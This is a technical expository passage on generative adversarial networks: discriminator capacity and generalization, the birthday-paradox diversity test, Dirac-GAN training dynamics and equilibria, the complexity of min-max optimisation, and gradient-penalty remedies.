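*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) analyses a trade-off in choosing the class of discriminators. The class must be large enough that a distance of zero implies equal distributions, but small enough that its discriminators' average outputs on a sample match those on the full distribution.

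The first requirement is easy to meet. A discriminator class meets it if weighted sums of its members can approximate every bounded continuous function. Single neurons that apply max(0, ·) to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant form such a class. If every neuron of this kind has the same average under both distributions, so does every weighted sum of neurons. These sums are wide networks, which can approximate any continuous function, so no continuous function can separate the distributions and they must be equal. Linear functions don't meet the requirement because their weighted sums are also linear.

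A neural net distance that is small but not zero is much less informative. For single-neuron discriminators, Zhang and colleagues bounded a stronger distance, close to the Wasserstein distance, by the neural net distance raised to the power 2/(d + 3), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the neural net distance is 0.01, the bound is 0.1 in one dimension but 0.99 in 784 dimensions, which is almost uninformative. Larger networks give a stronger distance, which is one reason to use them even though a single neuron is enough in principle.

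Larger discriminator classes also fit chance patterns in the sample more easily. Zhang and colleagues showed that the resulting error depends on how well the discriminators can fit random labels, and that for a fixed class it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. This explains why restricting the discriminator often helps training. Their analysis also suggests why the likelihood of held-out data can fall while the GAN loss improves. A small neural net distance guarantees a small KL divergence only if the ratio of the two densities meets strong conditions, which is unlikely for images.

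Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, argued that the trade-off is less severe than it looks, because a discriminator only has to detect the differences that a particular family of generators can produce. For Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, single-neuron discriminators are enough. The distance they define is at most the Wasserstein distance and, if the Gaussians are equally wide in every direction, at least 1/√d of it, up to a constant. For generators that are invertible networks, a special discriminator with one more layer than the generator is enough. A small distance then rules out substantial mode dropping, and the number of samples needed grows only polynomially.

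Bai and colleagues concluded that the lack of diversity in real GANs may come from poor optimisation rather than too little data or too weak a discriminator. Their guarantees mostly assume that a generator in the family can reproduce the data distribution, and their experiments used synthetic data. The conjecture fits Arjovsky and Bottou's finding that a newly trained discriminator easily separated real from generated images. But it does not refute the result of Arora and colleagues, which concerns discriminators not matched to the generator.

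### When the discriminator memorises the training set

A discriminator that is too large for its data causes the opposite problem. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) starts from the fact that a finite set of real images and a finite set of generated ones almost surely share no images, even if p_g equals p_data. The best discriminator for these two sets therefore outputs 1 on every real image and 0 on every generated one, instead of 0.5 on all of them.

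As G improves, more of its images could pass for real, but D's training labels still mark them as generated. To fit these labels, D has to memorise individual images. Thanh-Tung and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer can separate real from generated images if its number of parameters is proportional to the number of images times the number of pixels. For real datasets, they estimated this number at between a few million and hundreds of millions, comparable to the discriminators in use at the time.

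Such a discriminator pulls G towards particular training images. Suppose D always keeps a gap of 0.2 between its outputs on a real image and on a nearby generated one. D's average slope between the two images is then 0.2 if they are one unit apart, but 20 if they are 0.01 apart. G's update averages the slopes over a batch, so one generated image very close to a training image can dominate the update and move many others in the same direction, causing mode collapse around that training image.

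Thanh-Tung and colleagues demonstrated the overfitting with samples from two bell curves. After 10,000 training steps, the discriminator's output looked very different from the ideal output, and a larger sample did not fix the problem. Their analysis also supports keeping k small, which Goodfellow and colleagues had done partly to prevent overfitting.

Training time also affects what the generator learns. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, analysed a simplified GAN in which an adjustable probability density replaces the generator network. If training runs long enough, the density converges to the training sample. If training stops early, the error in Wasserstein distance does not have the exponential dependence on dimension seen in the bell-curve example.

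Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and have no discriminator, show a similar pattern. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found that large diffusion models generalise before they start to memorise, and that the time until memorisation is proportional to dataset size. Their experiments support the idea that when training stops can matter as much as the size of the network, but they do not show that image GANs follow the same law.

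### The birthday-paradox test

Researchers first tested GANs mainly for copying. They compared generated images with the closest training images, or moved gradually from one noise vector to another and checked that the images in between looked plausible. A generator that can produce only a small set of new images can pass both tests.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a way to estimate the size of the support. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over half, although there are 365 possible birthdays. In general, if N outcomes are equally likely, a sample of about √N of them is quite likely to contain a duplicate. Their test has four steps:

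1. Generate s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches.

If at least half of the batches contain a duplicate, the estimated support is about s². The exact formula for equally likely images gives 0.72 s², but the test is meant for rough estimates. Generated images are almost never identical in every pixel, so a duplicate means two images that a person would consider essentially the same.

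Arora and Zhang first tested GANs trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photos of about 11,000 celebrities. For DCGAN, a standard image GAN, batches of about 400 faces were enough to find duplicates, which implies a support of at most about 160,000 faces. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. ALI needed batches of about 1,000, which implies a support of about a million faces. That is five times the size of the training set, but still far fewer than one would expect for human faces. The duplicates did not closely match any training photo, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

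Arora and Zhang then varied the size of the DCGAN discriminator, in what they called a crude first test. The estimated support grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters before levelling off, much as the theory of Arora and colleagues suggests. The test covered only one architecture, but it is still the most direct evidence that the discriminator's limited capacity affects real training.

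The experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small object photos with 6,000 per class, tested each class separately. It used Stacked GAN, which had the best quality score on this dataset at the time.

| Class | Batch size at which duplicates are likely | Implied support |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile, frog | 50 | 2,500 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 10,000 |
| Horse | 200 | 40,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 90,000 |
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 250,000 |

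For automobiles and frogs, the implied support size was smaller than the number of photos in the dataset. Diversity also varied a hundredfold between classes for the same generator, which an average over all classes would have hidden.

The test can find duplicates even when the support is enormous. If one image has a 10% chance of appearing and the others are all different, a batch of 20 contains that image at least twice about 61% of the time. Arora and Zhang replied that such unevenness is also a failure of the GAN. The test also needs sharp images. It was inconclusive for bedrooms, where the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and for variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model whose faces were too blurry to compare. A cruder similarity measure misses duplicates, so the estimates of support size are best read as upper bounds.

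### Later measures of diversity

Replacing the human judge with a face-recognition network makes the test faster but changes what it measures. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used one such network, FaceNet, to decide whether two generated faces were the same, and estimated about 60,000 faces for its own GAN, three times its 20,000 training images. That figure depends on how similar two faces must be for FaceNet to count them as the same, so it is not directly comparable with estimates based on human judgement.

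Researchers now also measure quality and diversity separately. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. A generator that only ever makes one perfect face has high precision and very low recall. Density and coverage are modified versions that are less sensitive to outliers. All four depend on how researchers measure closeness between images, which they usually do by comparing features from another network.

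An adversarial loss does not always reduce diversity by these measures. *GAS* (2025) describes a method that lets a diffusion model generate images in fewer steps. Adding an adversarial loss to the method's training increased recall and coverage, measured on 50,000 generated images against 50,000 images from the original, slower model. This setting is much easier than training a GAN from scratch, because the original model already covers the data and provides a target for the faster one. Researchers are still working on collapse in GANs, as the title of *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) indicates.

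### What a guessing discriminator proves

The discriminator used in training is unreliable for evaluating the generator, because it may perform at chance when its own training is unfinished, or it may have memorised the training images. A better test is to train a new discriminator. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a version in which the new discriminator is trained on one part of a held-out set of real images and tested on the other part, together with newly generated images.

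If a well-trained new discriminator of a given size also does no better than guessing, and the samples are large enough, the neural net distance for that size is probably small. Arora and colleagues point out that a small distance may be enough for images to look realistic, because people would be fooled too if human vision works like a network of moderate size. But Zhao notes that the distance can be small either because the distributions are close or because the discriminators are too weak to detect the difference.

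Making the discriminator larger does not necessarily resolve this ambiguity. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses an idea from cryptography, the pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. A pseudorandom generator that stretches 100 bits to 200 can produce at most 2^100 different strings, a tiny fraction of the 2^200 possible.

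Chen and colleagues showed how to build such a function into a small generator network with a fixed number of layers. The generator's output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, yet no discriminator of polynomial size can tell them apart, even with unlimited data. An exponentially large discriminator could, but nobody could train one. The theorem assumes that a certain simple type of pseudorandom generator exists, which cryptographers widely believe. It shows that a generator can fool every discriminator of polynomial size without learning the target distribution. Because this generator was designed by hand, whether ordinary training produces such generators remains outside the theorem.

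We learn more about the generator when the discriminator succeeds than when it fails. On equal numbers of real and generated images, no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 1/2 plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a discriminator classifies 70% of fresh images correctly, that distance must therefore be at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% gives a lower bound of zero, which holds for any two distributions, so the generator may have learned the data distribution or may be drawing from a fixed set of images.

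## Why gradient training circles the solution

In gradient descent-ascent, the generator G steps down the gradient of a function while the discriminator D steps up the gradient of the same function. This method can fail to converge even when the game has exactly one solution and D can detect every difference between G's output and the data. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, demonstrated this with a GAN that has only two parameters.

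### A GAN with two parameters

The data in this example are a single point at 0. The generator ignores its noise and always outputs the number θ. The discriminator has one weight, ψ, and gives an input x the score ψx, where a positive score means "generated", the reverse of the convention used so far. Mescheder and colleagues call this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. The value function is

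L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0)

Here f is the function that the loss applies to scores. In the original GAN, f(t) = −ln(1 + e^(−t)), which has slope 1/2 at 0. In a Wasserstein GAN, f(t) = t, which has slope 1 everywhere. The term f(0) is constant because D always gives the data point a score of 0.

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0. L doesn't depend on θ when ψ is 0, or on ψ when θ is 0, so neither player can gain by moving alone. The simple form of D does no harm here, because maximising L over ψ still gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to scale and a constant, as it would if D could be any function.

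G moves θ in the direction −f′(ψθ)ψ, and D moves ψ in the direction f′(ψθ)θ, where f′ is the slope of f. Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. D's updates raise ψ, since that raises the score of the generated point, and a positive ψ then pushes θ down towards 0. But ψ keeps rising while θ is positive, so it is largest when θ reaches 0, and it pushes θ past the solution. Once θ is negative, ψ starts to fall, and the same overshoot happens in the other direction.

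With infinitely small steps the path is a perfect circle. The rate of change of θ² + ψ² is

2θ · (−f′(ψθ)ψ) + 2ψ · f′(ψθ)θ = 0

The two terms cancel for any f, so the distance from the solution never changes.

### Simultaneous and alternating steps

Real training takes steps of finite size. In simultaneous training, both players compute their gradients at the current point and then move together. With learning rate h, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + h²f′(ψθ)². Each step follows the tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it, so the path spirals outwards from any starting point at any learning rate.

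With f(t) = t and h = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, per step, and by a factor of 1.64 over 100 steps. Starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the generator passes the data point after 16 steps, when θ is −0.03 and ψ is 1.08. A full turn takes 63 steps. A smaller learning rate only slows the spiral. At h = 0.01, 1,000 steps turn the players through about the same angle as 100 steps at h = 0.1, and the distance still grows by a factor of 1.05.

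In alternating training, G updates θ first, and D then updates ψ using the new θ. With f(t) = t, the quantity θ² + ψ² − hθψ stays constant, so the points lie on an ellipse. For h = 0.1 and the same starting point, the distance from the solution stays between 0.976 and 1.026 at every step. For the original GAN loss, Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles in simulation and no sign of convergence.

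Giving one player extra steps does not stop the cycling either. If G takes n_g steps and D takes n_d steps per round, the players keep cycling while h f′(0)√(n_g n_d) is below 2 and diverge above that. With f(t) = t and five D steps per G step, the ratio Arjovsky and colleagues used for the Wasserstein GAN, the players diverge when the learning rate exceeds about 0.89.

The non-saturating loss, which trains G to raise ln D(G(n)), does lead to the solution if the steps are infinitely small, but Mescheder and colleagues describe the convergence as extremely slow. The pull towards the solution shrinks with the cube of the distance, so halving the distance from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 190 turns around it. When both players update at once with a step size of 0.1, the outward drift cancels this pull at a distance of about 0.45, and the players circle there.

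### How eigenvalues decide local convergence

A general test tells whether training converges near an equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, the update of each parameter is almost a weighted sum of how far all the parameters are from their equilibrium values. The Jacobian is the table of these weights. For the Dirac-GAN it is

| | Effect of θ | Effect of ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Update of θ | 0 | −f′(0) |
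| Update of ψ | f′(0) | 0 |

An eigenvalue of this table is a number μ = a + bi that describes one pattern of movement around the equilibrium. Over a training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), the pattern grows or shrinks by a factor of e^(at). The imaginary part b sets how fast it rotates. If every eigenvalue has a negative real part, training converges from every starting point close enough to the equilibrium, provided the learning rate is small. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, training does not converge in this way. If the largest real part is zero, the outcome depends on terms that the Jacobian ignores.

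For the Dirac-GAN, the eigenvalues solve μ² + f′(0)² = 0, so they are ±f′(0)i and the linearized dynamics are a pure rotation. The ignored higher-order terms do not make training converge either, because θ² + ψ² stays constant.

Training on a single loss never rotates in this way. Raising one weight changes the slope for a second weight by the same amount as raising the second changes the slope for the first, so the Jacobian is symmetric and its eigenvalues are real. In a zero-sum game, one player reverses the sign of its gradient, which breaks the symmetry. An encoder and an adversary can circle for the same reason G and D do.

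Rotation also limits the learning rate when training converges. Simultaneous steps converge only if the learning rate h is below 2|a|/(a² + b²) for every eigenvalue a + bi. If a = −0.01 and b = 1, the limit is about 0.02, and at a learning rate of 0.01 it takes about 14,000 steps to halve the distance to the solution. If a = −1 and b = 1, a learning rate of 0.5 halves it in two steps. In earlier experiments, Mescheder and colleagues found that real GANs often have eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis, where a is nearly zero.

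### Convergence for distributions with densities

GAN training does converge locally under some conditions. Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, analysed simultaneous steps for general networks near an equilibrium at which p_g equals p_data and D gives every real image a score of 0. They showed that the Jacobian there has the form

| | Effect of D's parameters | Effect of G's parameters |
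|---|---|---|
| Update of D's parameters | −Q | P |
| Update of G's parameters | −Pᵀ | 0 |

Q measures how strongly the loss pulls D back to a score of 0 on the data. P measures how a change in G alters D's gradient, and Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. The bottom right entry is 0 because a discriminator that scores everything 0 gives every generator the same value, so the loss does not directly pull G back.

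The pull on D alone is enough to remove both players' errors, because the coupling P transfers G's error to D. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that all eigenvalues have negative real parts if every change in D's parameters alters its scores on the data and every change in G's parameters alters D's gradient. Directions that lead only to other, equally good equilibria are exempt.

In a small example, the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the generator multiplies noise from the same range by a number a, and D's score is wx². The solution is a = 1 and w = 0. With the original loss, the eigenvalues are −0.05 ± 0.33i, so each turn around the solution removes about 61% of the remaining distance. With the Wasserstein loss, they are ±0.67i, so training circles the solution without getting closer. This happens because Q is proportional to the curvature of f at 0, and the Wasserstein loss uses f(t)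 = t, a straight line with no curvature.

The theorem requires the loss to be curved at 0, which excludes the Wasserstein GAN. It also requires every generator close to the solution to produce the same set of possible images as the data, even if with different probabilities. Distributions with a density over the whole image space satisfy this. The result covers only a neighbourhood of unknown size around the equilibrium, and assumes that the equilibrium exists. G does not have to match the data exactly if D is linear in its parameters and cannot tell the two distributions apart near the equilibrium.

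### Why images escape the theorem

The Dirac-GAN breaks the condition on possible outputs, since any generator with θ ≠ 0 produces a point that never occurs in the data. Its friction is also zero. D's score at the data point is ψ · 0 = 0 for every ψ, so changing ψ doesn't affect D's loss there.

Real images cause the same trouble, because they appear to lie near a thin surface. Mescheder and colleagues point out that the data constrain D's scores only on that surface. Even if G produces exactly the right distribution, the loss does not penalise a slope in D's scores at right angles to the surface, and that slope pushes G's images off it. Gradient penalties, which are loss terms that penalise such slopes, damp the circling.

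A very narrow data distribution is almost as bad, even if it has a density. Suppose the data follow a bell curve of width σ centered at 0, and the generator produces an identical curve centered at θ. Mescheder and colleagues give the eigenvalues for this case, which for the original loss are as follows.

| Width σ | Eigenvalues | Distance left after one turn | Largest learning rate that converges |
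|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 ± 0.43i | 3% | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.0025 ± 0.50i | 97% | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | −0.000025 ± 0.50i | 99.97% | 0.0002 |
| 0 | ±0.50i | 100% | none |

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers the first three rows, but in practice a GAN with σ = 0.01 would hardly converge. Mescheder and colleagues identified two kinds of stable equilibrium that some unregularised GAN architectures may have, but it is unclear when these exist for high-dimensional data.

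### Equilibria with mixtures of generators

A GAN with networks of limited size may have no solution, unlike the cases discussed so far. It trains one generator and one discriminator, so each player in effect uses a pure strategy, and a game restricted to pure strategies may have no equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Arora and colleagues give an example in which the real data are three equally spaced points on a circle. The generator also has three points, so it can reproduce the data exactly. D has three parameters, and each places a bump of high scores somewhere on the circle. If all three generated points start at the same real point, D's best response is to move its bumps to the other two. At least two of the bumps land on the same point, and all three generated points then move there. This cycle repeats forever, so fully optimising each player before the other moves does not guarantee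 convergence either.

Arora and colleagues proved, however, that a game with a mixture of generators has an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. If D has p parameters, roughly p ln p/ε² generators are enough, and at this equilibrium D outputs 1/2 on every input. The proof assumes nothing about the data, but it requires that a generator can come arbitrarily close to producing any single image.

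One network with about p² parameters, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε, can implement the mixture. It runs all the generators at once and uses an extra noise input to switch off all but one. This gives an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies.

Mixtures also helped in practice. Arora and colleagues trained a mixture of five generators and five discriminators on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small object photos. They evaluated the results with the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety on which the real photos score 11.24. The mixture scored 7.72, against 7.16 for a single GAN of the same design and 7.34 for one with five times as many parameters. The gain is modest, and the Inception Score does not measure whether the mixture was closer to an equilibrium.

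### GANs with no equilibrium

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) studies generators that cannot reproduce the data. For example, the data might follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while the generator outputs wn + u, where n is standard normal noise and w is between −1 and 1. The generator gets closest to the data in Wasserstein distance at w = 1 and u = 0, where its curve is centered correctly but too narrow. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium would have to pair this generator with a critic that is a best response to it.

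The best critic here is f(x) = |x|, because the data lie further from 0 on average than the generated numbers do. But if the critic stays fixed, the generator can raise its average score without limit by increasing u and moving its curve away from 0. So no equilibrium exists, even though the best generator is well defined. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the original GAN and other common versions also have no equilibrium in this setting.

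If the data are instead narrower than anything the generator can produce, the best critic is −|x|. The generator then does best by staying centred on 0 and as narrow as it can be, so an equilibrium exists even though the generator cannot match the data.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard versions of image GANs on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces for 200,000 generator steps each, then froze D and trained G for another 10,000. If the GANs had been at an equilibrium, G's loss could not have improved. In all six cases it improved rapidly, and the images lost all their quality. The GANs had therefore produced good images without being at an equilibrium. The experiment cannot show whether an equilibrium existed somewhere else.

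### Solutions for a game with an order of moves

A Nash equilibrium suits players who move at the same time, but in the GAN objective G moves first and D responds. The solution of such a sequential game, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, is the generator that does best once D has made its best response. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) compares the two ideas using f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where one player changes x to lower f and the other changes y to raise it. Wherever both slopes are zero, f is at a peak in both x and y or at a trough in both, so one of the players can always gain by moving. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. It does have a sequential solution, because the second player can reach the maximum of 1 for any x, which makes every x equally good for the first player.

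A sequential solution always exists if the function is continuous and the strategies lie in a closed and bounded set. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so Jin and colleagues defined a local version. A pair (x\*, y\*) is a local minimax point if

- y\* is a local maximum of f(x\*, y), and
- for every small enough radius r, x\* is a local minimum of the highest value that f(x, y) reaches with y within r of y\*.

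The first player's moves are thus evaluated after the second player responds. In the function −x² + 5xy − y², the point (0, 0) is not an equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0 the first player can lower the value by moving x in either direction. But the second player's best response to any x is y = 2.5x, which makes the value 5.25x², so moving x away from 0 raises the value. The point (0, 0) is therefore a local minimax point. Every local equilibrium is also a local minimax point, but the converse is false.

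Whether gradient descent-ascent finds this point depends on the players' relative learning rates. With equal rates, the eigenvalues are ±4.58i, so the players circle. If the second player's rate is even slightly higher, their real parts become negative and training converges. Jin and colleagues proved more generally that, as the ratio of the second player's learning rate to the first's goes to infinity, the stable points of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where f has no curvature in some direction of y. The Dirac-GAN is one of those cases, and Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates did not make it converge.

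Some games have no local minimax points, and a global minimax point need not be a local one. For example, let f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. The global solutions are x = 0 with y = π or −π. The y that maximizes f jumps from near −π to near π as x crosses 0. At either solution, the slope of f with respect to x is not zero, so a gradient step moves x away.

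Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a compromise, the proximal equilibrium. It is an equilibrium of a modified game in which D may adjust to each generator but pays a penalty for moving far from its current state:

V_λ(G, D) = max over D′ of [V(G, D′) − λ‖D′ − D‖²]

*On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that a very large λ gives the ordinary equilibrium and a λ near 0 gives the sequential solution. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the best generator of a Wasserstein GAN is part of a proximal equilibrium, even when the original game has no equilibrium.

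### How hard the general problem is

Finding even a local solution of a min-max problem can take an impractical amount of computation. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) defines an approximate local solution as a point where neither player can gain more than ε by moving at most a distance δ. For small enough δ, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete if one player's choice limits the other's. PPAD-complete problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for them. For larger δ, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

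Shared constraints are unusual in machine learning, since the weights of G do not limit those of D. Results from 2026 removed this restriction.

| Work | What it proves |
|---|---|
| *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) | Finding local min-max points is PPAD-hard even if every variable has its own separate range |
| *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) | Finding points where neither player has a useful slope to follow is PPAD-complete for a simple class of cubic polynomials |
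| Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* | The same search is PPAD-hard for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms |
| *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) | With only one number per player, the problem is hard for CLS, a smaller class that includes finding the resting points of gradient descent |

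These results depend on the widely held belief that PPAD and CLS problems have no fast algorithms. Without that assumption, *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) shows that any method that learns about the function only by querying it at chosen points can need exponentially many queries to find an approximate resting point. No efficient method of the gradient-descent type can therefore work on every min-max problem. By contrast, when minimising a single function, a gradient method can find an approximate resting point in a reasonable number of steps, even if the function is not convex.

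These worst-case results show that some functions are hard. A GAN's value function might have extra structure that makes it easier, but any proof that GAN training converges must use such structure.

### Conditions under which training provably converges

Min-max problems become tractable if the second player's problem is easy. For example, if f is concave in y, every local maximum in y is a global one, and efficient methods exist even when the first player's problem is not convex. Jin and colleagues analysed a method that finds a nearly optimal y in each round before taking one gradient step in x. It does not cycle, and the remaining slope shrinks over more rounds, down to a level set by the error in y. For neural networks, however, nobody can guarantee a nearly optimal D in each round.

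Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved convergence for a class of games between two neural networks, neither of which has an easy problem. The proof relies on hidden convexity. The loss is complicated as a function of the weights, but simple as a function of the networks' outputs, where one player faces a bowl and the other a hill. Their theorem has four main conditions:

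- Each network has two layers and a smooth activation function.
- The loss has a strongly curved term for each player's own outputs, plus a term that multiplies the two players' outputs by fixed numbers.
- The weights start at suitable random values drawn from a bell curve.
- The players take alternating steps.

If the networks are also wide enough, training reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. In a wide network, each weight has to move only a little. The main part of the proof shows that alternating steps keep the weights close to their starting values, where small changes can still move the outputs in every direction.

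The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of inputs. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 1.3 million units per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms, and 10,000 images would need a thousand times more. For ordinary minimisation, a width proportional to the number of examples is enough.

The theorem's second condition requires each network to run on its own fixed data, with the outputs combined only in the loss. A standard GAN does not satisfy this condition, because D takes G's images as input. The theorem shows that some neural min-max games avoid the worst-case hardness, but whether and when ordinary GAN training does so is still an open question.

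## Loss terms that make GAN training settle, and what GANs now achieve

The Dirac-GAN circles its solution because nothing flattens the discriminator's score once it has a slope. Some researchers add a term to a player's loss to damp this motion, and others keep the losses and change how the players update their parameters. Adding a term is risky because a generator that minimises the sum of two losses may settle on a distribution other than that of the data.

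### Zero-centred gradient penalties

Mescheder and colleagues proposed two simple gradient penalties for D's loss:

R1 = (γ/2) Mean_x[‖∇D(x)‖²]

R2 = (γ/2) Mean_n[‖∇D(G(n))‖²]

∇D is the list of slopes of D's score with respect to each pixel, ‖∇D‖² is the sum of their squares, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. R1 averages ‖∇D‖² over real images, and R2 averages it over generated ones. Both are called "zero-centred" because they are lowest when the slopes are zero.

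In the Dirac-GAN the score is ψx, so the slope is ψ everywhere and both penalties equal (γ/2)ψ². The penalty adds −γψ to D's update, which pulls ψ back towards 0. The eigenvalues become −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²), and their real parts are negative for any positive γ. The table shows the results for f(t) = t with simultaneous steps and a learning rate of 0.1.

| γ | Eigenvalues | Average change in distance per step |
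|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±i | × 1.005 |
| 1 | −0.5 ± 0.87i | × 0.954 |
| 2 | −1 (twice) | × 0.900 |
| 10 | −0.10 and −9.90 | × 0.990 |

With γ = 1 and a start at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the generator still overshoots the data point, but only to −0.20 and then to 0.04 on the other side. After 100 steps, less than 1% of the original distance remains. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty keeps D so flat that G receives little signal, and training slows again.

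The data distribution remains a solution. When p_g equals p_data and D is flat, the penalty is already at its minimum, and neither D nor G has a gradient to follow. If some score separates the two distributions, D can still improve its payoff by using a small multiple ε of that score. The gain is proportional to ε and the penalty to ε², so the gain is larger for small enough ε. In the Dirac-GAN with f(t) = t, D's best response is ψ = θ/γ, and the value of the game is θ²/(2γ), which is smallest at θ = 0, where the generator matches the data. Without the penalty, D has no best response unless θ is 0, because a steeper slope always gives it a higher payoff.

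Mescheder and colleagues proved that with either penalty, both simultaneous and alternating steps converge from any starting point close enough to the solution, if the learning rate is small. Their theorem, unlike Nagarajan and Kolter's, covers images that lie on a thin surface. It assumes that G can reproduce the data and that D can detect every small departure from them, and it does not specify how close the starting point must be. In their image experiments, training without a penalty soon collapsed to a few modes. With R1, training was stable on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

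An older remedy, instance noise, adds random noise to every image before it reaches D. In the Dirac-GAN, this turns both points into bell curves, which gives D's loss curvature and damps the rotation. With the original loss, noise with a standard deviation of 1.41 eliminates the rotation. Two distributions blurred by the same Gaussian noise are equal only if the originals were equal, so the noise doesn't move the solution.

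### Penalties centred on one, and limits on steepness

WGAN-GP, a later version of the Wasserstein GAN, replaces weight clipping with a penalty that is lowest when the critic's gradient has length 1. The penalty targets 1 because that is the steepest slope allowed, and the best critic usually reaches it.

This penalty removes the solution of the Dirac-GAN. Even if the generator is already on the data point (θ = 0), the penalty pushes ψ from 0 towards 1 or −1, and the slope then pushes the generator off the data. Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP does not converge on this example. Clipping also fails there, because the best ψ jumps from −1 to 1 when θ changes sign, and a critic that takes a fixed number of steps per round cannot keep up. WGAN-GP has nevertheless worked well on images, and Mescheder and colleagues left the explanation to future research.

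Spectral normalisation limits D's slope through the architecture. It divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If the nonlinear functions between layers do not stretch differences either, D's slope is at most 1. The Dirac-GAN has a single weight, so normalising it would fix the slope at 1 or −1 and rule out a flat discriminator. A deeper network can still be flat under this limit, so p_g = p_data remains a solution, but the limit does not itself make D flatter.

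### Changing the steps instead of the loss

Giving D a higher learning rate than G leaves the losses, and therefore the solution, unchanged, but it can strengthen the damping that a penalty provides. On the Dirac-GAN without a penalty, if D's rate is r times G's, the eigenvalues are ±√r f′(0)i, so the players circle the solution faster without getting closer. With a penalty of weight γ = 1, f(t) = t and r = 4, both eigenvalues are −2, so the rotation disappears and each step at a generator learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor of about 0.8.

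In extragradient methods, each player takes a trial step, computes its gradient at the trial point, and then applies that gradient from its starting point. On a circular path, the gradient at the trial point has already turned slightly inwards, which cancels the outward drift. For the Dirac-GAN with f(t) = t and learning rate h, the distance to the solution changes by a factor of √(1 − h² + h⁴) per step, or 0.995 at h = 0.1. Optimistic methods get nearly the same factor without a trial step, by moving along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Both methods leave the solution unchanged because all the gradients are zero there. But the damping per step is weak because it shrinks with the square of the learning rate, and at h = 0.1, 61% of the distance is left after 100 steps.

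Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, use a method from control engineering that treats training as a moving physical system and adds a feedback force opposing each player's velocity. In their test on the Dirac-GAN, the ordinary method kept cycling, while theirs spiralled into the equilibrium. They proved that near an equilibrium the velocities shrink exponentially if the feedback is strong enough. This proves that the parameters come to rest, but the evidence that they rest at the solution comes from the experiments.

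### Judging each generated image against a real one

Friction makes training settle, but it does not stop G from leaving out parts of the data. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, combined both gradient penalties with a different adversarial loss, the relativistic pairing loss:

L = Mean over n and x of f(D(G(n)) − D(x))

As in the Dirac-GAN, a higher score means "generated", and D's updates raise L while G's updates lower it. L now pairs each generated image with a real one and depends only on the difference between their scores.

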